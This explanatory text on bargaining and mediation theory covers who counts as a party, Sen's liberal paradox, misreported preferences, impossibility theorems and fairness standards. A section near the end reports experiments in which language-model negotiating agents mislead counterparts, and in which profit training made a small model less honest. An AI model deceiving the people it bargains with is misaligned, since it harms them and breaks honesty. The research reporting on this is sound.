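Whether a deal is efficient depends on who counts as a party. For the three people who sign the agreement, leaving at seven is wasteful, because leaving at four could give each of them more. But if we also count Hugo, leaving at four is wasteful, because he could pay the crew 15 to leave at seven. That would give them 95, and he would be 5 better off than if he put up with the noise.

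Including Hugo in the mediation doesn't protect him by itself, since he would lose a vote by three to one. The baseline, meaning what happens if the parties don't agree, matters more to him. If the boat leaves at four unless everyone agrees otherwise, he and the crew have a joint gain of 10, and under an equal split he pays the crew 15 for quiet he may think he was already entitled to. If the boat needs his consent to leave before seven, he loses nothing, and the crew won't try to buy his consent, because the early start is worth only 10 to them and costs him 20.

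### Affected or bound

Political philosophers call the question of who should take part in a decision the boundary problem. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects, and the all-subjected principle gives one to everyone the decision binds. Andrić (2020) explains in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* that "binds" can mean either legally obligates or coerces. Only the all-affected principle gives Hugo a say in the crew's agreement, because it affects him but doesn't bind him. The all-subjected principle gives a tenant who is abroad all year a say in the closing time for the tenants' building, even though it barely affects her.

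Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether "affected" should cover actual, probable or merely possible effects. If only actual effects count, we can't tell who should take part until the decision has been made, because it affects Hugo if the crew choose four o'clock but not if they choose seven. The philosopher Robert Goodin therefore included everyone any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everybody. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but concludes that the principle then can't draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

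Being affected by a decision doesn't always justify a say in it. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) cites Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who may suffer a great deal but get no vote on whom someone marries. Being bound by a decision isn't enough either, since a teacher can set an exam without her pupils' consent. The chapter concludes that no single principle works everywhere, and that the answer depends on the purpose of the activity and on what is practicable. It also separates who decides from whose interests the deciders must consider, so the crew may be entitled to choose their own hours and still be wrong to ignore Hugo.

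The chapter's author, an Italian then living in Britain, expected the 2016 American presidential election to matter more than the Brexit referendum, but felt more wronged by being excluded from the referendum. The author suggests this was partly because Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, and partly because they had moved there on terms that others then changed without them. A mediator could apply this reasoning to Hugo, who would have a stronger claim to take part if the boats left at seven when he opened his guesthouse than if they had always left at four.

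Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that we should settle three questions together: who decides, what is on the agenda, and whom the decision applies to. A mediator can therefore also suggest narrowing the agenda. If Hugo can't attend, the crew can agree on their shares and leave the departure time out of the deal. If the deal has to cover the departure time, the mediator should at least refuse to recommend terms that impose a serious loss on an outsider without consent or compensation.

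### People who cannot speak for themselves

Some people could speak for themselves, but there are too many of them to invite. For AI training, Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a representative sample, letting people elect representatives, or letting them delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals may need someone appointed to speak for them. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, also mentions proxies for future generations.

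Suppose the crew can earn 90 a season only by taking so many fish that later crews will earn much less. A proxy could bargain for the later crews, but it can only guess the information that bargaining rules require. It also has nothing to bargain with, because people who don't exist yet can't walk away, and without a deal they get whatever fish are left. The number of proxies is arbitrary too. If everyone at the table gets an equal share, one proxy beside the three crew members gets a quarter, while ten proxies together get ten thirteenths.

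Giving the proxy a narrower role avoids most of this guesswork. It could be allowed to block any plan that would take the fish stock below a stated level, but not to claim a share of the profit. Someone would still have to choose the level, which a biologist can help with, but nobody would have to invent utilities for people who don't exist.

### Two readers and one book

Even when everyone affected is present, respecting what they all want can conflict with letting each of them run their own life. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) shows this with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy even more making Prude read it.

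| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

The conflict takes three steps:

1. If the only question is whether Prude or nobody reads the book, it is Prude's own business. He prefers nobody, so "nobody" must rank above "Prude".
2. If the only question is whether Lewd or nobody reads it, it is Lewd's business. He wants to read it, so "Lewd" must rank above "nobody".
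3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle "Prude" must rank above "Lewd".

Together these rankings make a cycle, so every outcome ranks below another. Sen proved that no rule that handles every combination of preferences can both respect unanimous preferences and give each of two people the final say over even one pair of options. The proof doesn't use Arrow's independence condition, so giving it up doesn't help. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended the result to people who describe the same events differently.

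### Can Prude and Lewd trade their rights?

If each man exercises his right, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both would prefer the reverse, so they could sign a contract in which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) replies that this outcome is perfectly liberal if both are free to make such a contract, since a right to decide what you read includes the right to trade that decision away.

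Allan Gibbard gave a formal version in 1974, which Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes as a system of alienable rights. Roughly, people give up a right when insisting on it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome they like no better than the one they were trying to avoid. If Prude insists on his right that nobody read the book rather than he himself, Lewd's right then leads to Lewd reading it, which Prude likes least. So Prude waives his right, which breaks the cycle, and he reads the book.

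The contract is hard to enforce, though. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread, and Lewd would rather read it in secret. Somebody would have to check that Prude was reading and Lewd wasn't, which would intrude on the private lives their rights are meant to protect. People also have to choose to waive a right, and we can't infer that choice from their rankings. Prude might prefer the outcome of the trade but refuse on principle to make it, and Gibbard's rule would still have him read the book.

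Another reply redefines rights. According to Suzumura, several theorists followed Nozick in treating rights as permission to choose certain actions, whereas Sen had treated them as power over society's ranking of outcomes. Prude and Lewd may then each choose whether to read the book, and nobody has violated a right if they both dislike the outcome. This removes the contradiction by accepting that free people will sometimes miss a joint gain.

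The paradox is a bigger problem for an arbitrator than for a mediator. An arbitrator who ordered Prude to read the book because both men preferred that outcome would override his right to decide whether to read it, whereas a mediator can mention the trade and let them refuse it.

### Spite

Prude and Lewd agree only because each cares about what the other reads. If we counted only what each man wants to read himself, Lewd would read the book and the conflict would disappear. That raises the question of whether some preferences should count at all.

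People sometimes want others to do badly. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes "money burning" experiments, in which people pay to make others worse off. Such preferences can help a person in bargaining. Let x and y again be what Ana and Ben get from the workshop itself, and suppose Ben resents Ana so much that each unit she gains lowers his utility by a quarter of a unit. Nash's rule now maximises x(y − x/4), and the schedule moves from (60, 45) to (45, 56.25), so Ben gets 11.25 more from the workshop because he dislikes Ana. If he were fond of her, and each unit she gained raised his utility by a quarter of a unit, the rule would select (90, 22.5), and he would get 22.5 less than in the original schedule.

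Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, argued in a 1977 essay that we should exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. On his view, our reason to help people get what they want is goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards Ben can't require us to help him hurt Ana. Ben remains a full member of the moral community, and his other preferences count as much as anyone's. But the exclusion creates a problem for Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that the group is indifferent whenever every individual is. That assumption now holds only for the preferences left in the sum.

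The main objection is that somebody has to decide which preferences to filter out. The formula y − x/4 could describe Ben whether he hates Ana or thinks she is taking more than she deserves. A mediator that excludes his resentment may therefore be excluding a complaint about justice and replacing his values with its own. Prude's wish to keep the book from Lewd could similarly be meddling or sincere concern.

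This is a good reason not to discount preferences secretly, but counting everything isn't neutral either, since it gives Ben an extra 11.25 units. I would have the mediator ask each person only what the hours are worth for their own work, and tell them that the question is limited in this way. Ben can still raise a complaint about fairness, which the mediator can discuss openly with both of them. Even if he is merely spiteful, (60, 45) leaves him at 45 − 15 = 30 by his own measure, so he still has a reason to sign. If he is fond of Ana, he can give her some of his hours.

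### Mistaken and adaptive preferences

Ben might want Mondays only because he thinks the timber arrives then, when it arrives on Wednesdays. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones, roughly those a person would have with the relevant facts. A mediator could give Ben Wednesdays, assuming he would want them if he knew. Telling him about the delivery is better, because he may have another reason for wanting Mondays. But if the mediator learned the delivery day from Ana in confidence, it needs her permission first.

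Adaptive preferences, which people have scaled down to fit what they can get, are harder to correct with a fact. Suppose Gita has never earned more than 12 in a season and says she wants no more. A rule based on what people say they want would give her 12, while the Shapley value would still give her 18. Gita may be content with a simple life, and it would be condescending to treat her modesty as damage. The mediator can tell her what similar crews earn, assure her, if it is true, that she won't lose the job by asking for more, and then ask again what she wants.

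### When reflection creates a joint gain

Asking again can also help people whose interests seem directly opposed. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first each sees only a choice between sharing it and fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realises he wants the fruit for its seeds, and the baker realises she wants the rind for its zest.

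Suppose the arborist and the baker each value the whole orange at 10 and half of it at 5. If the fruit is worth 8 to the arborist and the rind is worth 8 to the baker, giving him the fruit and her the rind raises both from 5 to 8. If those parts were worth 6 instead, each would get 6. If both valued the fruit and rind in the same proportions, reflecting on their preferences would gain them nothing.

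London and Mohseni's theorem about Nash's rule generalises this example. It assumes that:

1. Each person's present valuation of a share equals the average of what they expect to think after reflecting.
2. Each is genuinely uncertain what reflection will reveal, and the two people's uncertainties are independent.
3. They can divide the newly distinguished parts separately, and the value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts.
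4. More of a part is always better, but each extra piece adds no more than the one before.
5. There is some chance that they will weight the parts differently.
6. Reflection costs nothing, and the fallback stays the same.

According to the theorem, both people can expect to get more under Nash's rule if they reflect than if they don't. This is true on average, so a particular person may still discover something that leaves them worse off.

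Even as a claim about averages, the conclusion is too strong. London and Mohseni reason that when new options raise the largest Nash product, both people benefit. But Ana and Ben's second bench raised the largest product from 2,400 to 2,700 and cut Ana's gain from 80 to 60. The same can happen with the orange. Suppose half the fruit and half the rind are each worth 5 to the baker, smaller pieces are worth proportionally less, and anything beyond half adds almost nothing. Before reflection, Nash's rule splits the orange in half, which gives the arborist 5 and the baker about 10. The arborist then realises that the fruit is worth 9 to him and the rind only 1. The rule now gives the baker half the rind but only about 28% of the fruit, so he gets about 7 and she gets about 7.8. She already had nearly all the benefit she could get from an orange, so she could only expect to lose from his reflection.

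The conclusion is safer when the value of each part is proportional to how much of it a person gets, as in the 8 to 2 example, and getting nothing is worth 0. Nash's rule then gives each person at least half of what the whole orange turns out to be worth to them, so neither can expect to lose.

A second theorem covers zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. One player divides an action into two more specific versions, and each version changes both players' payoffs by small, independent random amounts that average zero. Both players can then expect to do better, provided they reach the equilibrium that is best for them jointly. The result depends mostly on the changes being independent, because independent changes almost never cancel exactly, so the game stops being zero-sum. London and Mohseni note that the result fails if every refinement keeps the players'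 interests opposed, as in chess or poker. Two heirs who each want the larger share of a bank account are in a similar position, unless one of them needs the money sooner.

Ana and Ben's workshop gives a mediator more options, because hours there differ in time of day, noise level and available tools. The mediator can ask each of them what they need the hours for, and any change of mind is then their own. But asking Ana about Saturdays may itself persuade her that Saturdays are important. Asking both of them the same open question first reduces that risk.

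## What happens when parties misstate what they want?

Ana and Ben can give a mediator false answers. Nash's rule gives them (60, 45) when neither has anywhere else to go, and (70, 37.5) when Ana has a bench across town worth 20. If the mediator can't check, Ana can gain the same 10 units by inventing the bench. If both exaggerate their fallbacks, they can lose the deal. Suppose Ana claims a fallback of 80 and Ben claims one of 45. Meeting both claims would bring 3x + 4y to 420, over the limit of 360, so the mediator would wrongly conclude that they have nothing to gain from an agreement.

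Misreporting can also make an unfair division look fair. When Ana and Ben divided the cottage, boat and piano by adjusted winner, honest reports gave each of them about 58.6 points. Suppose Ana finds out that Ben put 45 points on the cottage, 35 on the boat and 20 on the piano. Instead of her true 60, 10 and 30, she reports 46, 33 and 21. She still wins the cottage and the piano, but her reported lead is smaller, so she gives Ben only 35% of the cottage instead of 52%. By her true values she now gets 68.9 points, while Ben drops to 50.8. The division looks equitable to the mediator because the reported scores are 50.8 each.

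This lie hurts Ana if she guesses Ben's points wrong. If Ben had put 50 points on the cottage, 30 on the boat and 20 on the piano, the same false report would have lost her the cottage and left her with about 37 points, when she would have got 57 by reporting honestly. Collecting the points in secret therefore discourages such lies, though less so between heirs who have known each other all their lives.

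### Hiding caution

Under Nash's rule, people can also gain by misstating their attitude to risk. In the earlier tariff negotiation, where the country wanted a high tariff and the European Union a low one, the result depends on whether each side reports a linear utility or a more cautious square-root one:

| | Union reports linear | Union reports square root |
|---|---|---|
| Country reports linear | 1/2 | 2/3 |
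| Country reports square root | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, showed that when two people divide a single good, each does best by reporting a linear utility, whatever the other reports. Both obviously want more of the good, so they can lie only about how much they dislike risk. The rules don't let anyone claim to enjoy risk, so the least cautious report allowed is a linear utility, which means indifference to risk. Both people report this and end up with equal shares.

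Many people would find equal shares fairer than the result of honest reporting, which gives the more cautious party a smaller share. But a mediator who expects this could propose equal shares at the start, without asking about risk.

With several goods, people can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no single lie is always best. Suppose Ana and Ben have only ten mornings and ten evenings to divide. Ana values a morning at 3 and an evening at 1, and Ben's values are the reverse. If they split the mornings and evenings equally, each gets 20. If Ana takes all the mornings and Ben all the evenings, each gets 30. In one equilibrium, both claim to value mornings and evenings equally, so the mediator rates every division that gives them ten sessions each as equally good. The mediator breaks the tie by following a suggestion they both make, and they both suggest the division that gives each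 of them 30.

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) showed that, for a large class of bargaining rules, two people who report linear utilities in equilibrium get a division that a competitive market could have produced if each had started with half of everything. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extended the result to larger groups and to shared goods, under an extra assumption about preferences, and suggested that a planner could allow only linear reports. Without that restriction, misreporting can lead to a division that is inefficient under the parties' true preferences.

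### Votes that misstate a ranking

Suppose five tenants use the Borda count. Three rank the gym first, the library second and the playroom third. A fourth ranks the library first, the playroom second and the gym last. The fifth, Lea, ranks the library first, the gym second and the playroom last. The gym and the library tie on 7 points, and the gym wins because it has more first places. If Lea puts the gym last instead, it drops to 6 points and the library wins.

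Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that other voting rules can't avoid this problem without a serious drawback. Their theorem covers every rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If such a rule accepts all combinations of rankings and at least three options can win, either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, or one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among those options always wins.

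Each condition suggests a way to avoid the problem. With only two options, nobody gains by lying in a majority vote. The same is true of choosing the median favourite when preferences are single-peaked. If three tenants want to close at 9, 10 and 11, the median is 10. The tenant who wants 9 can't make the result earlier by asking for 8, and asking for a time after 10 would make it later.

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) extended the theorem to lotteries, for voters who rank the options without ties. Every strategy-proof rule then amounts to a random choice among simpler rules, each of which either depends on one voter's ballot alone or can pick only between two fixed options. For example, we could draw one ballot at random and adopt its first choice. We could also draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them, though this may exclude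 an option that every voter ranks first.

With three or more options, if the rule must also never pick an option that everyone ranks below another, the only possibility left is choosing a dictator at random. This can be very wasteful. Suppose one tenant values the gym at 10, the library at 9 and the playroom at 0, and another values the playroom at 10, the library at 9 and the gym at 0. Drawing one of their ballots at random and following it gives each an expected 5, although the library would give each 9. Gibbard also proved that if the rule must never produce a lottery that everyone would swap for another, the same voter must always be dictator.

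These theorems show that someone can gain by lying in some situation, not that lying usually helps. To gain from her lie, Lea needed to know how four other people would vote. But a mediator who promises that honesty is always the best policy has to give up something else people want from a fair rule.

### A buyer and a seller

Money makes honesty easier to reward, but it doesn't solve the problem of parties misstating what they want. Suppose Dina, one of the hot-dog vendors, has a spare cart that Carl might buy. Each knows what the cart is worth to them and thinks the other's value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1,000.

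If both values were known, Carl would buy the cart whenever his was higher. The probability density of a gap d in his favour is 1 − d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or about 167 dollars.

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple way to trade when the values are private. Both people submit a sealed price, and if Carl's bid is at least Dina's ask, they trade halfway between. By asking for more, Dina gets a better price if they trade but makes a trade less likely. In equilibrium, with prices in thousands of dollars, she asks for 2v/3 + 1/4 when her value is v, and he bids 2w/3 + 1/12 when his is w. If the cart is worth 300 dollars to her and 500 to him, she asks for 450 and he bids about 417, so they don't trade and they lose a joint gain of 200 dollars.

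With these strategies, they trade only when Carl's value exceeds Dina's by at least 1/4. Integrating d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1 gives an expected gain of 9/64, or about 141 dollars. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades but lose only 16% of the possible gain, because the missed trades are the ones with the smallest gains.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can do better in this case. More generally, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade under these conditions:

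1. The two values are independent, and each person knows only their own.
2. Each value can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap.
3. Both people care only about their expected gain in money.
4. Neither expects to lose by taking part, whatever their own value is.
5. Nobody outside the trade adds money.
6. Both follow equilibrium strategies, so neither could gain by acting differently.

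The theorem covers haggling, auctions and every other set of rules, because a mediator could reproduce the result of any of them using confidential reports. The mediator would ask both people for their values, work out what each would have done under the original rules, and carry out the result. If Dina could gain by lying to the mediator, she could also have gained by acting differently under the original rules. So it is enough to study procedures in which honesty is an equilibrium.

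The impossibility arises because the gains from trade are too small to make honesty the best choice for both parties. Suppose Carl's value is slightly higher than 0.6. He could claim that it is 0.6 and keep the difference whenever they trade, so honesty must give him at least that much more than he would expect if his value were 0.6. His expected gain must therefore rise with his value at a rate equal to his chance of trading. If every worthwhile trade happens, that chance equals his value w, so he must expect at least w²/2, which averages 1/6 over all his possible values. By the same argument, Dina must also expect an average of at least 1/6. The trades produce an average gain of only 1/6, which is half of what the two of them need together.

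### What a mediator could relax

An outsider could pay the missing 1/6. For example, when Carl reports the higher value, he could pay what Dina reported and she could receive what he reported, with the mediator covering the difference. Neither person's report would then affect their own price, so honesty would always be best. But the subsidy would average 167 dollars per negotiation and rescue trades worth only 26, with the rest making Carl and Dina richer.

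Parties can avoid the need for a subsidy by agreeing to a procedure before they know their own values. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that a procedure from earlier research achieves every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but some people who already know their values would expect to lose by joining. If Carl and Dina sign up before they know what the cart is worth to them, both can expect to gain. Business partners could do this by agreeing on a buyout procedure when they start the firm.

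Ownership matters too. If Carl and Dina each own half the cart, whoever reports the higher value can buy the other's half for a third of that report. Neither knows whether they will buy or sell, so exaggerating could raise the price they pay. If their values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, honesty is an equilibrium, both expect to gain, and the cart always goes to whoever values it more. Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study when fully efficient trade is possible with two assets instead of one in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*.

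The impossibility also disappears if the ranges of possible values don't overlap. If Dina's value is certainly below 400 dollars and Carl's is certainly above 500, a price of 450 is always acceptable to both.

When none of this is possible, a mediator can still name a fixed price and ask each side for a yes or no:

| Procedure | They trade when | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both values known | Carl's value is higher | $167 |
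| Best possible with private values | Carl's value is at least $250 higher | $141 |
| Fixed price of $500 | Dina's value is below $500 and Carl's is above it | $125 |

The fixed price achieves three quarters of the full gain, and each person does best by answering honestly, whatever the other does. The sealed-price equilibrium earns 16 dollars more but requires both people to judge the odds correctly. Čopič and Ponsatí (2015), in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*, proved that if a procedure must work whatever the traders believe about each other, the best procedures are equivalent to a price chosen at random in advance. For a small sale between strangers, the simplicity of a fixed price is probably worth the lower gain.

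### The multimatum

A fixed price doesn't help two people who must share one decision and can't pay each other. For this case, Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, designed a procedure that doesn't require the mediator to ask about preferences at all. Suppose Ana and Ben must choose a closing time between 8 p.m. and midnight:

1. Ana offers a list of times, which can include whole stretches of the evening.
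2. Ben either picks a time from her list, which ends the matter, or rejects the list.
3. If he rejects it, he must offer a list of his own that covers at least as many minutes as hers.
4. Ana must then pick a time from his list.

Suppose Ana's favourite time is 8:24, and she likes other times less the further they are from it. Ben's favourite is 10:00, and he minds each minute too early twice as much as each minute too late, so he likes 9:30 and 11:00 equally. If Ana offered only 8:24, Ben could reject it and offer only 10:00. She does better to offer every time from 8:00 to 9:30 and from 11:00 to midnight, two and a half hours in all. The best times for Ben on this list are 9:30 and 11:00, and in equilibrium he picks 9:30. Rejecting the list wouldn't help him, because his own list would also have to cover two and a half hours. His best option would be to offer every time from 9:30 to midnight,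 and Ana would pick 9:30.

For each of them, 9:30 is at least as good as 62.5% of the possible times. Echenique and Núñez define a compromise as an option that makes the smaller of the two people's percentages as large as possible. They prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the procedure leads to a compromise, and that every compromise results from some such equilibrium. The proof requires a continuous range of options, few ties in either person's preferences, and a compromise that each person would prefer to adjust slightly. Under these conditions, each person gets an option at least as good for them as half of the options.

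The procedure helps when two people know each other well but the mediator knows nothing about them. Ana has to predict Ben's reply to choose her list, so the theorem doesn't cover strangers with private preferences. The procedure also requires both people to accept the result, so it suits an arbitrator, or parties who agreed in advance to follow it, better than a mediator whose proposals either person can refuse.

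The mediator still has to decide which options count and how much weight each gets. If the range started at 6 p.m. instead of 8, the compromise would move to about 9:22, even though neither person's favourite is before 8. By weighting some minutes more than others, the mediator can make almost any efficient time the compromise, as long as it is neither person's favourite. Echenique and Núñez say they have not solved the ethical problem of comparing people's gains.

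### Honesty among AI bargainers

If people send AI agents to bargain for them, a mediator needs to know how honest those agents are. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models buy and sell cheap goods such as rice and soap, with the same model playing both sides. Each negotiation lasted up to six rounds. In each round, the buyer and seller sent a message and a price at the same time, and once the bid reached the ask, they traded at the midpoint. Both sides knew each other's limits in some trials, only one did in others, and neither did in the rest. Each model completed 80 trials of each arrangement.

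GPT-5.2 judged the honesty of the informed side from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both limits, the results were:

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the gain | Informed seller's honesty | Uninformed seller's share of the gain | Informed buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
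| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 1.09 | 68% | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 1.04 | 64% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 1.20 | 62% | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 1.13 | 67% | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 1.25 | 64% | 1.23 |

The informed agents misled the other side but still got less than half the gain, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. The uninformed agents were fairly trusting, scoring 2.25 to 2.69 on a similar scale for credulity. But in about two thirds of trials they opened with a price beyond the other side's true limit, because they didn't know that limit. The informed agents made more moderate opening offers and conceded more.

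The exact honesty scores depend on the judge. A second model, GLM 5.2, classified more of the statements as outright lies, though it ranked the experiments in nearly the same order. In the human check, one of the researchers rated only 20 trials. The experiment also provides little evidence about missed trades, because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's. For rice, for example, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would always have worked. The models reached a deal in at least 97.5% of trials.

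Training for profit made a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, less honest, although honesty was not part of the reward. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by 45% of the available gain and lowered its honesty by 0.35 points. Training it as a seller lowered honesty by up to 0.72 points, and in one version the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. Training both sides together led to fewer deals and reduced the total gain by up to 14% of what was available.

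Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a larger tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, with 15,000 negotiations among five leading models that had private limits. The most successful model opened aggressively and then conceded gradually, and it got the largest share of the gain and the most deals. A model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer. An owner who picks an agent by its results will therefore tend to pick one that overstates its demands, so a mediator shouldn't treat the agent's opening position as a report of what its owner needs.

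### An AI that keeps both sides' secrets

One proposal is to let both sides give private information to an AI system that reveals only the terms of a deal, or that no deal is possible, and then deletes what they told it. The system could run on secure hardware that hides the data even from the machine's operator and lets both sides check which program is running.

People often hide their limits because the other side could exploit that information later, especially if the talks fail. With an AI mediator running on secure hardware, two companies could find out whether a merger is possible without showing each other their finances. The hardware removes the need to trust a human go-between, though it can't prove that the language model will treat both sides fairly.

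However, secrecy doesn't make honesty the best strategy. Myerson and Satterthwaite's mediator already receives both reports in confidence, and the limit of 9/64 still applies. If the system splits the difference between the reported values, Dina's best report for a cart worth 300 dollars to her is still 450 dollars. She also has no reason to fear exposure, because Carl never sees her report.

The system could make honest reporting an equilibrium by exaggerating on both sides' behalf. It would approve a trade only when the reported values were at least 250 dollars apart, at the price that the sealed offers would have produced. But if the true values were 300 and 500 dollars, it would have to reject the trade even though the honest reports showed a gain of 200 dollars. If it approved such trades anyway, Carl and Dina would expect this and start misreporting again. A program that both sides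 can inspect may keep to such a rule better than a person would, though it can't stop them from talking again afterwards.

The terms can also reveal the other party's value. Suppose Dina's value is 300 dollars, Carl's is 700, and the system sets a price of 500. Dina knows the formula and her own value, so she can work out Carl's. If the system let her try again with different reports, she could find his limit even without a formula. Each answer of "deal" or "no deal" could halve the remaining range, so ten tries would narrow a range of 1,000 dollars to about one dollar. The system therefore has to accept only one binding report from each side.

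Confidentiality helps most when it makes people willing to share evidence. The impossibility theorem assumes that nobody can prove their value, but Ana could show the system a rental quote for the bench across town without letting Ben see it. The system could then check whether her fallback is real. No document shows how much she wants Saturdays, though, so even a careful AI interview would depend on her having a reason to answer truthfully.

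## What if the parties disagree about what is fair?

Suppose Ana and Ben tell the mediator the truth, and agree that each gets nothing without a deal. Ana thinks people should get equal fractions of their maximums, so she considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky schedule, (72, 36), fair. Ben thinks Nash's rule is fair, and it gives (60, 45). If neither will accept less than the share they consider fair, a deal has to give Ana at least 72 and Ben at least 45. That would bring 3x + 4y to 396, over the limit of 360, so they end up with nothing, although either schedule would have been far better for both.

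*Fairness motivation in bargaining* (Birkeland and Tungodden, 2013) models two people dividing a sum, each with a share they consider fair. The more someone cares about fairness, the closer their lowest acceptable share is to their fair share. The paper proves that no division is acceptable to both people if their fair shares add up to more than the sum and both care enough about fairness, and that an acceptable division always exists if the fair shares add up to exactly the sum.

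In one experiment, people typed text at a high or low price per word, set at random, and then bargained in pairs over their joint earnings. Only 1 of 15 pairs needed more than five rounds when both people had typed the same amount at the same price, compared with 22 of 97 when the amounts or prices differed.

People also tend to favour standards of fairness that benefit them. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) cites a study in which one person had worked 7 hours for $25 and another had worked 10. On average, people who imagined they had worked the 10 hours thought they should get $35.24, while people who imagined they had worked the 7 hours thought the other person should get $30.29. In the bargaining experiments in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), the size of this bias strongly predicted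 how long simulated strikes lasted. So Ana may sincerely believe in her rule, but partly because it gives her 72.

### Accepting less only if the other side loses too

Ben could give in and take (72, 36), since 36 is better than nothing. But if people knew he would do this, anyone bargaining with him would have a reason to adopt a standard that favoured them. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a compromise in which you may accept a deal that is unfair to you, but only if the other side also gets less than you consider their fair share.

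Ben thinks Ana's fair share is 60, so he can accept less than 45 if she gets less than 60. Ana can accept less than 72 if Ben gets less than 36. Both conditions hold at (59, 35). This schedule wastes some of the workshop's time, but it is much better than no deal. Neither of them gains by insisting on their own standard, because Ana would have got 60 by accepting Ben's and Ben would have got 36 by accepting hers.

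They still have to decide how much the other side should lose. Suppose that for every unit Ben falls below 45, he wants Ana to fall r units below 60, and that for every unit Ana falls below 72, she wants Ben to fall r units below 36. The best deal that both would accept is:

| Penalty r | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 | no deal | no deal |

Stuart Armstrong suggested the version without a penalty in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Each person then gets exactly what the other thinks they deserve, which is the best result in the table for two sincere people. But Ana's own standard no longer affects her gain. If she claimed that (80, 30) was fair, she would still get 60 and Ben would drop to 30, so she could hurt him, or threaten to, without losing anything herself. With a penalty of 0.1, the same claim would lower her gain from 59.0 to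 58.3. A small penalty therefore seems worth the loss it causes unless the two trust each other.

The penalty also works only if Ana can't make up the loss elsewhere. Yudkowsky points out that selling someone half as much at an unfairly low price doesn't punish them if they can buy the other half from another seller at the same price.

The scheme assumes that each person already has a standard, and it protects only people who stick to theirs. If Ana knows that Ben will never give up (60, 45), she does best by adopting his standard and getting 60. But if Ben knows she will adapt, he does better by claiming that (40, 60) is fair.

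### Refusing by chance

Another commenter suggested sometimes refusing unfair offers, at random, instead of agreeing on a wasteful deal. The simplest example is the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide 10 dollars and both get nothing if the other refuses.

Suppose the responder considers 5 fair and gets an offer of 4, which would leave the proposer with 6. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects 6p. This is less than 5 as long as p is just under 5/6, so the proposer would have done slightly better by offering 5. In general, if the proposer would keep k dollars, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/k:

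| Offer | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Responder expects about |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.33 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.14 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.56 |

Refusing every offer below 5 would also deter unfair offers, but if the proposer sincerely thought that a 6 to 4 split was fair, both players would lose the whole 10 dollars. Random refusal loses only a sixth of it on average. Ben can treat Ana's proposal of (72, 36) in the same way. He accepts with a probability just under 60/72, again 5/6, so she expects slightly less than 60 and he expects about 30.

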